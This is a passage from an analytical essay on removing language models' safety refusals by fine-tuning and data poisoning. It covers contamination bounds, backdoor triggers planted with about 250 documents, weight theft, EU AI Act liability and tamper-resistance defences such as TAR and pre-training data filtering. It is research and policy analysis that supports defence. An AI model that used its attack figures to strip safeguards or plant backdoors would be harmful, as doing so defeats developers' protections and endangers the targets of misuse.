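At a contamination rate of one third, the limit on error is already 50%, the same as flipping a coin. At one half or above, no guarantee remains, and Kearns and Li define their error rates only below one half. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) still cites the result for the point that, in several adversarial models, the noise rate is essentially a lower bound on the best achievable error.

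The theorem applies to every learning algorithm, however much data and computing power it has. It requires only that the possible rules include two that conflict in both directions, as the rules about C and D do, while agreeing on at least one event of each class. But it concerns learners that must succeed whatever the honest data look like, so a learner that faces easier data may do better. Random errors are also much less harmful than errors an attacker chooses, and many learners can cope with random mislabelling of almost half the examples.

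Kearns and Li also show that a learner with enough data can keep its error within ε if the attacker supplies less than ε/4 of the examples. For 10% error, the learner can tolerate up to 2.5% contamination. It does this by choosing a rule that disagrees with as few examples as possible, though finding such a rule may take an impractical amount of computing.

When a customer writes the whole fine-tuning set, β is 1 and the theorem offers the provider no reassurance. But it doesn't prove that the safeguards must fail, because the learner in the theorem has only the sample from which to infer the true rule, while the provider starts with a model that already refuses. The provider could keep every refusal by ignoring the upload and returning the model unchanged. This is roughly the advice of Barreno and colleagues, who say that as the adversary's control over the data increases, the learner's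 best strategy is to ignore data that may be tainted. That is difficult for a provider because customers are paying for the model to learn from their data.

### A detector whose attacker supplies every new point

The 2006 paper also analyses an attacker with complete control of the incoming data. Barreno and colleagues describe a simple detector that represents each network event as a point in space. It computes the mean of its training points and treats anything within a fixed radius of that mean as normal. The accepted region is a circle in two dimensions and a *hypersphere* in many. The detector keeps retraining, but it adds a new point to its training data only if the point falls inside the current sphere. The attacker supplies every new point and wants the detector to accept an intrusion that lies outside the sphere.

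The attacker's best strategy is to place points at the edge of the sphere, on the line from the centre to the intrusion. Each point moves the mean, and the sphere with it, towards the intrusion. The number of points needed depends on *N*, the number of honest points the detector started with.

1. The first attack point lies one radius from the mean, so adding it moves the mean by 1/(*N* + 1) of a radius.
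2. The mean now averages one more point, so the next attack point moves it by only 1/(*N* + 2).
3. After *M* attack points, the displacement in radii is *D* = 1/(*N* + 1) + … + 1/(*N* + *M*), which is at most ln(1 + *M*/*N*).
4. Solving for *M* gives the attacker's minimum effort:

*M* ≥ *N*(*e*ᴰ − 1)

Barreno and colleagues state this bound, which Kloft and Laskov (2010) derive in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*. With 1,000 honest points, an attacker needs about 1,718 points to move the sphere by one radius and about 19,086 to move it by three.

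By then the attacker has supplied 63% of all the detector's data in the one-radius case and 95% in the three-radius case. The bound therefore remains informative well past the point where the Kearns and Li limit stops being so. The two results don't conflict, because the bound limits how fast a particular detector can go wrong without guaranteeing that it will stay accurate.

The honest points protect the detector because it never discards them. The original thousand stay in the mean however many points the attacker adds, so each new point moves it less than it otherwise would. The attacker's own earlier points have the same effect. Without any honest points at the start, the first attack point moves the mean by a full radius, the second by half a radius and the third by a third. Eleven points are then enough to move the sphere three radii, compared with about 19,086 when there are a thousand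 honest points.

This example supports the causative label in one respect. *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner* (Joseph, Nelson and colleagues, 2019), from a later textbook, still classes this kind of poisoning as causative, although in the simplest version the attacker supplies every new point. An attack can evidently be causative even when the attacker controls all the new data. But the learner in the example is protected because it keeps its old data, which fine-tuning doesn't normally do.

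### Why gradient training loses this protection

Kloft and Laskov studied what happens when the detector has a limited memory, as it must if it is to adapt to changes in legitimate traffic. In the simplest version, the detector treats its mean as an average of *n* points, where *n* never grows. Each new point *x* moves the centre *c* by the same rule:

*c*′ = *c* + (1/*n*)(*x* − *c*)

An attack point at the edge of the sphere now always moves the centre by 1/*n* of a radius, so *M* attack points move it by *M*/*n* radii. With *n* = 1,000, moving the sphere three radii takes 3,000 points instead of 19,086. The number of points needed grows in proportion to the distance instead of exponentially. Kloft and Laskov conclude that such a detector "cannot be considered secure".

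They also attacked a detector trained on real web requests. It kept a window of 250 points and discarded the old point nearest to each new one, a rule they had expected to make the attack harder. In attacks using exploits from 20 classes, the centre still moved in proportion to the number of attack points, but at about half the rate in the formula.

The limited-memory rule has the same form as a gradient step. If the loss on a new point is half the squared distance between *x* and *c*, its gradient is *c* − *x*, and a step with learning rate 1/*n* gives the update above. A detector that keeps all its data follows the same rule, but its learning rate shrinks with each point, from 1/(*N* + 1) to 1/(*N* + 2) and so on. Its security comes from that shrinking rate, which reflects how much data it has already processed.

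Whoever runs fine-tuning chooses a new learning rate, and the gradient comes only from the new examples. Although the trillions of tokens used in earlier training shaped the starting weights, they don't pull the weights back after each step as the honest points pull on the mean. A language model is far more complicated than a mean and can retain a lot of what it learned earlier, but nothing in the update rule guarantees that it will retain its refusals.

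A steady supply of honest data can restore the protection, even if the memory is limited. Suppose a share ν of the new points comes from the attacker and the rest are honest, with an average at the original centre. When the centre has moved *D* radii, an attack point pushes it outward by 1/*n* of a radius, and an honest point pulls it back by *D*/*n* on average. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)*D*, so the expected displacement never exceeds

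ν/(1 − ν)

This is the same formula obtained by inverting the Kearns and Li limit, but here it measures distance instead of error. An attacker who supplies 5% of the points can move the centre by at most about 0.05 of a radius in expectation, however long the attack lasts. At 50% the cap is one radius, at 90% it is nine, and at 100% there is no cap. The result assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest points as its centre moves. Kloft and Laskov therefore also analyse a detector that returns to a safe state and stops updating if it rejects too many honest points.

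A provider can imitate this supply by mixing its own safety examples into the customer's upload. In the detector, one honest point for every attack point would keep the centre within one radius. That figure doesn't apply to language models, because nobody can describe a model's refusals as a distance from a centre. But the detector example still explains why mixing in safety data is a reasonable defence and why the proportion matters.

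Kloft and Laskov's attacker has "append" permission, meaning they can send new data but not change existing data. Someone who can overwrite the centre doesn't need any attack points, so a bound on the number of points doesn't protect against them. The same is true of someone who edits the weights of a downloaded language model.

### The fraction depends on what counts as the dataset

Suppose a developer trains a model on 2 trillion tokens, and an attacker then fine-tunes it on 100 harmful examples of 200 tokens each. The attacker's 20,000 tokens make up 100% of the fine-tuning data, but only one part in a hundred million of all the data used to train the model.

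The Kearns and Li limit gives no useful prediction with either fraction. It is uninformative when the denominator is the fine-tuning set. If the denominator is all the training data, the limit permits an error rate as low as one in a hundred million, which would suggest that the attack is harmless, even though ten examples can remove most of a model's refusals.

The smaller fraction is misleading because Kearns and Li's reassuring result applies to a learner that considers its whole sample at once. Adding 20,000 tokens would hardly affect a learner that looked for the rule with the fewest disagreements across all 2 trillion. Gradient training instead processes the data in sequence, and the attacker's examples come last.

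Most of those 2 trillion tokens also aren't evidence in favour of refusing. Some are harmful text, which the model learned to continue. The honest examples that bear directly on refusals are in the much smaller safety-training set. If that set had 10,000 examples, the attacker's 100 would be about 1% of the total, which gives a third fraction and a third prediction.

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason why further fine-tuning first erodes whichever stage of training used less data. Treating training as data compression, they argue that fine-tuning damages alignment far more than it damages what a model learned in pre-training, possibly by orders of magnitude. In their experiments, fine-tuned models tended to revert towards their pre-training behaviour, especially larger models and those with more pre-training data.

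Reversion towards the base model would explain much of the damage from harmless data, since the base model refuses less. It can't fully explain the damage from harmful data, because the hundred harmful examples that Qi and colleagues used in 2024 made the safety-trained Llama-2-7B more harmful than its base version.

### Learning from a mostly dishonest dataset

Later theory offers guarantees even when attackers control most of the data. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) considers a dataset in which only a share α is honest and the rest may be anything. If α is one half, the dishonest points can be a shifted copy of the honest ones, and no method could tell which half is honest. In *list-decodable learning*, the learner instead returns a short list of answers and guarantees that at least one is accurate. If a tenth of the data is honest, the list would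 ideally have about ten entries.

This works because dishonest points that resemble the honest ones can bias the answer only a little, while those that would shift it far in another direction form a separate cluster. The learner can treat each cluster as a candidate.

A small trusted dataset can then be used to identify the right candidate. Charikar and colleagues call this the *semi-verified* model. The number of trusted examples needed to choose among *m* candidates grows only with the logarithm of *m*, so a few carefully checked examples can make a large, mostly contaminated dataset useful.

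The arrangement resembles hosted fine-tuning, in which the provider has some trusted safety examples and receives an upload it can't trust. But the theorems require α, the fraction of honest data, to be greater than zero. When honest data are in the minority, the guaranteed error in estimating an average grows roughly in proportion to 1/√α, and the list grows as α shrinks. If the attacker wrote the whole upload, α is zero and neither guarantee holds. Charikar and colleagues say that untrusted data clearly can't reduce the amount of trusted data a learner needs if we assume nothing about the untrusted data. The provider can then rely only on its own examples.

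The theory may be more relevant to an honest customer whose dataset contains some harmful examples by accident. But it assumes that honest data comes from the distribution the learner wants to learn about, and a customer's honest examples of summarising conversations contain no information about which requests to refuse. Harmless datasets such as Alpaca can also weaken refusals, so a model can lose its safeguards without any contamination, and that loss isn't inevitable even when all the data is contaminated. The main theorem also concerns convex problems, in which any local minimum of the loss is the best solution overall, and training a large neural network isn't convex.

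### A near-constant number of poisoned documents

More recent experiments cast doubt on limits stated as a fraction of the training data, even where the attacker controls only a tiny part of it. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Larger models need more training data, so the same number of documents made up a much smaller share of it.

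The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, even though the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier research had assumed an attacker who controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be about 260 million tokens for the largest model.

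In fine-tuning, the attack's success also depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's API. They think researchers should analyse poisoning by the absolute number of poisoned examples rather than their percentage.

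This finding supports the causative label to some extent. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples and not their share of the data, a customer who supplies all the fine-tuning data differs less from an ordinary poisoner than their shares would suggest. The finding also fits the idea that each gradient step affects the model regardless of how much data came before. When Souly and colleagues put more poisoned examples in each batch, the attack needed more of them in total, perhaps because the model has to take a certain number of steps on poisoned data.

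Kearns and Li's older guarantees limit a learner's error over all the inputs it is likely to meet. A model that misbehaves only after a rare phrase makes almost no errors by that measure, so the guarantees don't rule out a successful attack using 0.00016% of the data, and such an attack doesn't refute them.

The finding may not apply to removing a model's refusals across the board. Clean data does little to counteract a backdoor because clean examples don't contain the trigger. But an attacker who wants a model to comply with every harmful request has to overcome clean examples that show it refusing those same requests. The fine-tuning experiments included as many of these refusals as poisoned examples, and only the ordinary, harmless data grew to 100,000 examples. The experiments therefore don't show whether a large supply of refusals would force the attacker to use more harmful examples.

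Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, at rates that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. They didn't test whether backdoors planted in pre-training survive realistic safety training. The constant they observed over a 20-fold range of model sizes is strong evidence about those models, but it gives no lower bound on what a cleverer attacker would need.

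### A theorem that would settle the matter

The missing result is a lower bound on the work needed to reverse a safeguard. Let θ be the weights of the protected model, *h* a measure of harmfulness and φ the highest acceptable value. The theorem would show that

*h*(*a*(θ)) ≤ φ for every modification *a* that costs less than *B*

where *B* is a budget large enough to matter. This resembles the "weak resistance" in the work on immunization, but with a proof covering every attack within the budget instead of a test of a few. *B* can't exceed the cost of training a comparable harmful model from scratch, since an attacker could always do that.

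A few gradient steps can undo much of the safety training in the models that researchers have attacked so far, so *B* has to be very small for that training. A useful theorem would therefore have to be about a new kind of safeguard.

The theorem would also have to measure how much computation an attack takes, including any preparation, because neither the number of harmful examples nor the number of gradient steps applies to every attack. It would then cover downloaded weights as well as hosted fine-tuning, and it wouldn't include the contamination fraction.

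A provider that runs the training itself could use a weaker result. Suppose it limits how far each step can move the weights to a distance *s*, and allows *T* steps. The weights can then move by at most *sT*. If harmfulness rises by at most *L* for each unit of distance, the total rise is at most

*L* × *s* × *T*

This guarantee holds even if the attacker writes every example. But *L* may be enormous, since it has to allow for refusals that collapse within a few steps. The provider could make *s* tiny, but then the model would barely learn the customer's task. The provider would need a model whose refusals change slowly while its other behaviour can still change quickly, and a proof that this holds for any choice of data.

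An impossibility theorem would settle the question in the other direction by showing that any model that retains a dangerous ability, however its developer trained it, can be made to use that ability with little effort. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved a result of this type for defences that work by slowing training, but it does not cover other kinds of safeguard.

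## Who is attacked and who can defend: hosted fine-tuning, downloaded weights, stolen weights

No theorem yet limits how easily an attacker can remove the safeguards from a set of weights, so a developer's options depend on what it still controls after the attacker has acted. Four people might end up with the same model that never refuses. One fine-tuned it through a provider's API, another downloaded published weights and edited them, a third stole weights the developer meant to keep private, and a fourth passed a modified model on to other people.

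| | API customer | Downloader | Thief | Redistributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the training? | The provider | The downloader | The thief | Usually the redistributor |
| Who holds the altered model? | The provider | The downloader | The thief | Everyone who takes a copy |
| Whose restriction is broken? | The provider's | The developer's, if its licence or safety training counts | The developer's, first by the theft | The developer's, and perhaps a deceived recipient's |
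| Who is harmed? | The provider, and targets of misuse | Targets of misuse | The developer, and targets of misuse | Deceived recipients, and targets of misuse |
| Who can still respond? | The provider | People who protect the targets | The developer before the theft, others afterwards | Hosting sites, recipients and regulators |
| Which view fits best? | Causative attack | Capability transfer | New category, for the edit | Causative if recipients are deceived, otherwise capability transfer |

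The last row involves some judgement, especially for the thief and the redistributor.

### The customer of a fine-tuning API

When a customer fine-tunes a model through an API to remove its refusals, the provider runs the training, stores the new weights and computes each answer. This counts as an attack even on the capability-transfer view, because the customer breaks the provider's rules. The causative view fits best, though, because the customer influences the model mainly through training data.

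Before training, the provider can vet customers, for instance by offering fine-tuning only to organisations it knows, and screen their data. Customers can evade data screening, so the provider also needs later checks. After training, it can send the new model harmful requests and withhold the model if it complies. OpenAI did something like this with the versions of GPT-4o that Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned, and its checks on newly tuned models still seem to have included one for refusals in March 2026.

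While the model is in use, a separate classifier can check the model's answers and block harmful ones before the customer sees them. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights but not the classifier's, so the classifier may still block forbidden answers from a model that no longer refuses any request. The classifier may miss a phishing email that looks like an ordinary one, so the provider can also review an account's requests over time and close the account if they show misuse.

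The Stanford policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) lists output filtering among five possible mitigations and calls none of them foolproof. It also recommends that providers warn customers that the original safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and that they share the tools for restoring those safeguards. Most companies kept these tools private, even when they released the model. The two recommendations would help developers who weaken a model's safeguards by accident, but would not stop a hostile customer.

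### How close hosted models come to open ones

The Stanford brief is best known for its broader claim that fine-tuning APIs bring "the risk profile of closed models closer to that of open models". When it appeared in January 2024, policymakers were considering export controls and other restrictions on open releases. Henderson and colleagues wanted them to know that a customer could strip the safeguards from a closed model as easily as from an open one. In places they go further, writing that customising closed models results in "the same risks".

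The weaker version of the claim is well supported by the 2023 experiments of Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who stripped refusals from both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and the open Llama 2. The stronger version leaves out what happens after training. A provider that discovers abuse can delete the tuned model, and it can apply an improved output filter to every customer's model at once. Meta can do neither with copies of Llama 2 on other people's computers.

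Henderson and colleagues partly concede this. They say closed models may turn out to be easier to defend, with some loss of privacy, because the company might have to inspect all its customers' data automatically. They add that, in early 2024, more advanced attacks could overcome many of the defences even when a provider controlled access. The gap between open and closed models may therefore have been small in practice, but only the providers of closed models had the means to widen it.

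One way to widen it is to stop offering fine-tuning, which OpenAI is now doing. On 7 May 2026, according to its deprecation schedule, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it. On 2 July it shut out those that hadn't run a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, which for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 is only eight days after that date.

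The models that customers could still tune were already old. One customer wrote in a discussion on OpenAI's forum, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, that supervised fine-tuning was available only for versions of GPT-4.1, and fine-tuning by reinforcement learning only for o4-mini. If that is right, OpenAI offers no self-serve fine-tuning for the GPT-6 models it now recommends as replacements.

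OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule, so the withdrawal isn't evidence that the company thought the risk too high. The withdrawal also doesn't end hosted fine-tuning generally. In 2024, Henderson and colleagues listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as well as OpenAI among the companies that offered such a service or had announced plans for one. A customer OpenAI turns away can also fine-tune an open-weight model. But for OpenAI's newest models, the route the brief warned about is mostly closed.

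### The person who downloads weights

Someone who downloads the weights runs any further training themselves and keeps the result, so the developer can't monitor the training or close an account. The only remaining restrictions are the safety training and the licence, if it forbids removing safeguards. Any response to misuse must come from the people who protect its targets, so this case favours the capability-transfer view more than any other.

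A developer could still vet people before they download the weights. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) let a developer verify users and still call its licence free and open-source. But the guidelines also require such a licence to let recipients pass the model on, so verifying the first downloader gives the developer little lasting control.

### The thief of closed weights

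Stealing weights is a conventional security breach. The thief breaks into a computer, or gets help from an employee, and copies a file that its owner was trying to protect. The same methods could be used to steal customer records. In the vocabulary of 2006 this is an intrusion, and it need not alter the model or its training.

RAND (2024), a report on securing the weights of frontier models, argues that weights are worth stealing because producing them takes enormous amounts of computing, data and research. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal, and could then abuse the model "without restrictions or monitoring". The report cites a reported cost of $78 million for training GPT-4 and an estimate of less than half a cent for running a model for a thousand tokens.

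If the thief then edits the weights to remove the model's refusals, they run the same calculations on their own computer as a downloader would, and get the same result. The two differ only in how they got the file. The theft was complete before the edit began, so the breach would have been the same if the thief had left the refusals alone.

The capability-transfer argument only partly fits stolen weights. The thief does operate the copy, but the developer never released the weights, so release can't have been the decision that mattered. For the same reason, Henderson and Lemley's doubts about calling such edits hacking don't apply to a thief. The causative view doesn't help much, since the thief may not use any training data. A category based on write access describes the edit better, because an adversary has gained control of the parameters against the developer's wishes.

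The developer must do most of its defending before the theft. RAND's urgent recommendations include keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to them, and running programmes to detect hostile insiders. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by a co-author's company, there are 38 distinct ways to attack the weights, so no single measure is enough.

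One of RAND's longer-term proposals is to physically limit how fast data can leave the network. Frontier models take up terabytes, whereas their answers are short pieces of text, so a limit could slow the copying of weights while still letting answers through. At one megabyte per second, copying one terabyte would take about eleven and a half days, which would give staff time to notice. Even so, RAND thought in 2024 that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers, and that the necessary measures might take five years to develop.

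RAND defines five levels of security. *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, describes level 1 as protection against amateurs, level 3 against more advanced criminals or insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the target a priority. The speaker estimated that most frontier developers were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4. Companies don't publish this information, so the estimate is hard to check.

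Developers' commitments on security have mostly been voluntary. RAND cites frameworks that Anthropic and OpenAI published in late 2023, in which each company commits to safety requirements that depend on a model's capabilities and risks. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, EU law now requires providers of the most capable models, those with systemic risk, to have adequate cybersecurity to prevent theft, and the Commission has been able to enforce this with fines since 2 August 2026.

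After a theft, the developer can investigate and warn people but can't retrieve the copies. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing reports about Meta's Llama and a model from the French company Mistral. RAND sees no value in securing particular copies of a model once it is public. That reasoning seems to apply whether the developer or a thief published the weights.

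### The person who passes a modified model on

Whether a redistributor attacks anyone depends partly on what the recipients know. Suppose a company installs a model that its publisher describes as a customer-service assistant, but the model will help anyone commit fraud. The publisher has deceived the company, much as the hostile trainer in *BadNets* deceives a customer, and the broad use of "causative" fits because the company relies on a model that an attacker has corrupted. If the publisher says openly that the model never refuses, and people download it for that reason, the publisher is closer to a supplier of tools than to an attacker.

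More people can respond when a downloader shares a modified model than when the downloader keeps it private. A hosting site can remove the file, but not the copies people already have. A company can also compare a model with the developer's original before using it. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, suggest keeping the base model so that investigators can test both versions with the same requests to trace the source of a harmful output. If only the modified version produces it, the modifier is probably at fault.

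That test works well when fine-tuning has introduced an error, such as a false accusation against a real person. It is less conclusive when a model fails to refuse. The base model would pass by refusing, which would show that somebody removed the safeguard, but the harmful knowledge in the fine-tuned model's answer may still have come from the original developer.

### Legal responsibility for modified models

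The EU's AI Act places most duties for general-purpose models on the *provider*, roughly whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

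Removing refusals takes far less computing than that threshold. The Commission notes that the computing needed for training is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the amount of data. In the earlier case of 100 harmful examples and a model trained on 2 trillion tokens, one pass of fine-tuning would need about 33 million times as much computing to reach a third of that used in the original training. Removing refusals by weight orthogonalization requires no training.

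Someone who can't find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations for models with systemic risk and 10²³ for other general-purpose models, so a small fine-tuning job is still far below a third of either.

The Commission chose a relative test to treat large and small models alike. It assumes that a modification on that scale uses a lot of data and changes the model considerably. It concedes that few modifications may currently qualify, and says its approach may change. The test suits modifications that add new abilities to a model, but it can't detect the removal of safeguards.

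The underlying rule is more flexible than the computing threshold, which the guidelines call only "indicative". A model that has lost its refusals might well present a significantly different systemic risk. However, the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they use more than a third of the original computing. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

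In *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the law firm Orrick infers that the original provider remains responsible after smaller modifications, even for changes it didn't make. Orrick notes an exception when the modifier markets the modified model under its own name or trademark, which could matter to people who publish uncensored models under their own brand. Otherwise, the original developer might have to answer for a change it couldn't see or prevent.

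Hacker and Holweg argue that if the Act didn't cover modifiers at all, an organisation could fine-tune a model with systemic risk on hate speech and produce a much riskier chatbot. Nobody would have to assess or reduce the added risk, because the original provider wouldn't have done the fine-tuning and the organisation wouldn't count as a provider. The one-third test leaves much the same gap when the hate-speech dataset is small. They would combine a computing threshold with an assessment of whether the change introduces or amplifies risks. They also argue that anyone who substantially modifies a model becomes its "manufacturer" under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, and may be liable for defects.

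The Act treats the four people differently because it regulates putting models on the market. A downloader or thief who keeps an altered model for private use hasn't supplied it to anyone. A redistributor who uploads one may have put it on the market, even free of charge, if the upload is part of a commercial activity. In the Commission's examples, when a developer uploads a model to a repository, the provider is the developer, not the company that hosts the repository.

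Responsibility for hosted fine-tuning is harder to assign, because the customer chooses the data but the company that runs the API changes the model. The Commission would decide case by case which of them had modified the model, and says that control of the weights may be an important factor, which points towards the API company. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) also uses control, along with foreseeability and other principles, to allocate duties among model providers, fine-tuners and others.

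The guidelines may also discourage licences that forbid removing safeguards. Publishers of open models are exempt from some documentation duties if their licence is free and open-source, which the Commission takes to mean that anyone may alter the model without payment "or other restrictions". The Commission allows proportionate safety terms, but describes them as limits on where people use a model. A ban on removing safeguards limits how people alter the model, so a publisher that includes one might lose the exemption. Models with systemic risk don't qualify for the exemption, whatever their licence.

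A more specific EU rule could apply to some redistributors. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU has banned AI systems whose purpose is to create child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such content, and providers have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Someone who strips the safeguards from an image generator and offers it as an app could therefore break the law without intending to create such images. The ban may not cover a file of weights alone, because the Act treats a model as one component of a system, which also needs parts such as a user interface.

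### Whether an attack needs someone else's system

EU law can assign these duties without determining whether an attack has occurred, but a taxonomy of attacks needs a criterion for what counts as one. Suppose security researchers agreed that an attack must target a system that someone else operates. Using hosted fine-tuning to remove refusals would then be an attack, as would breaking into a developer's network or slipping an altered model into a company's product. Editing a downloaded copy would not be an attack, and neither would editing a stolen one, because the thief operates it, though the theft would still be a crime.

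Suppose they agreed instead that defeating a restriction the developer built into the model is enough to count as an attack. Deliberately removing refusals would then be an attack in all four cases, even when a hobbyist does it at home to write fiction. Researchers in software protection already use the word this broadly, while the Berkeley games assume that the defender still holds the model.

Experiments can't settle which of these definitions is right, since both sides can accept every measurement of how easily refusals can be removed. They would settle this part of the dispute by agreeing on whether an attack requires someone else's system. Experiments could still affect which definition people find useful. If a safeguard kept working on a stranger's computer, the developer would have something there to defend, and calling its removal an attack would be more natural.

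## Whether released weights can be made to resist tampering

If anyone who holds a model's weights can remove every safeguard with little effort, the capability-transfer view is right that release decides the outcome, because the developer has no useful defence left. If some safeguards survive, the way a developer trains a model can still protect people after release. This is more like the Berkeley game, in which a defender moves first and an attacker responds. People who want a new category of attack need such protection to be at least possible, since they propose to measure a defence by the work it forces on an attacker. The question matters less for the causative view, because a provider that hosts fine-tuning can also screen data and close accounts.

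Researchers have tried two main ways to stop attackers who couldn't train a comparable model from scratch. One is to train the model against simulated attacks so that later fine-tuning works badly, and the other is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data.

### Training against simulated attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Tamirisa and colleagues, introduced Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a safeguard that Che and colleagues and Kuo and colleagues later attacked. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training, which need not resist tampering. The developer then runs one optimisation inside another, much as Henderson and colleagues did with self-destructing models.

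1. The inner optimisation plays the attacker. It copies the current weights θ and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps. The copy ends up at θ + δ, where δ is the total change made by the attack.
2. A *tamper-resistance loss* measures how far the attack succeeded, and the software computes the gradient of this loss at θ + δ.
3. The outer optimisation uses that gradient to adjust the original weights, adds a second gradient that protects harmless behaviour, and discards the copy.

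With one simulated attack, the outer update is

θ(new) = θ − η [λ₁ ∇*L*(tamper)(θ + δ) + λ₂ ∇*L*(retain)(θ)]

where η is the learning rate and the two λs set the balance between resistance and usefulness. In practice, the first term is an average over several attacks. The second term rewards the model for predicting harmless text well and for keeping its internal activations close to what they were before this training.

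TAR treats δ as fixed, so it doesn't have to trace how a change in θ affects all 64 inner steps, as an exact calculation would. Moving θ then moves the attacked copy by the same amount, so TAR can use the copy's gradient in place of the original's. This is an approximation, because a real attacker's δ would change when θ does.

The results depended heavily on the choice of tamper-resistance loss. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the attacked copy for being uncertain, meaning that it spread its probability over many possible next tokens. After enough outer steps, this held the attacker back for the whole simulated attack. They chose this loss because the obvious alternative, maximizing the attacker's own loss, raised that loss sharply for the first few inner steps, but it then quickly fell again.

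They tested the result on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, where guessing scores 25%.

| Subject | No defence | TAR before attack | TAR after attack (average) | Best other method after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 61.3% |
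| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 44.3% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 41.3% |

These results were much better than those of any earlier method in the same tests, but the model also scored an average of 10.6 percentage points lower on questions about unrelated subjects.

TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreak prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% against a model with ordinary refusal training, and the TAR model was also worse at conversation. Some attacks that used small adapters, and some with learning rates unlike those in the simulations, also defeated TAR's safeguards on dangerous knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues showed that they could patch particular weaknesses, but a real attacker can look for an attack that the developer hasn't simulated.

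### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to make sure that the model had nothing to hide. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using unfiltered data for one model and filtered data for others. Their filter had two stages:

1. A simple text search looks for terms from a list that another language model had drawn up from 24,453 documents on biology relevant to weapons. Documents with fewer than two such terms go straight into the training data. More than 90% of documents pass at this stage.
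2. A small classifier reads the flagged documents and removes those it judges to be about the unwanted subject, so that an ordinary biology text can stay.

The classifier increased the compute used for training by less than 1%. For the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of those in the main training stage. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered ones trained on some documents more than once.

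The usual test of what the models knew, WMDP-Bio, uses questions about fairly harmless biology as a proxy for more dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a second version of the test that never showed the model the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer.

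The researchers then fine-tuned the models on scientific text about the missing subject. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, which is about 15,000 times as much text as a hundred harmful examples of 200 tokens each. Fine-tuning on harmless text didn't bring the knowledge back either. The same treatment quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Che and colleagues had tested this method under the name representation rerouting.

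Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily after reading the abstract of a particular paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking impaired their ability to use it, so the two methods complement each other. But no combination withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together.

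They point out that someone who can find the right passage could also read it without a model's help. That reduces the concern, though a more capable model might help a reader apply what the passage says. A company that hosts a filtered model could even make use of the weakness by connecting the model to a database of sensitive research for trusted users only. A developer can't separate trusted users from others once the weights are public.

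O'Brien and colleagues also tried to do more than withhold knowledge, by training models on false biology written by another language model. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the text was close enough to real biology to help them guess. The main result is also limited, because the models were small, had no chat training, and were weaker than other open models of their size. The researchers call for tests at larger scales, since nobody has established how well filtering works as models become more capable.

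### How the verdict depends on the test

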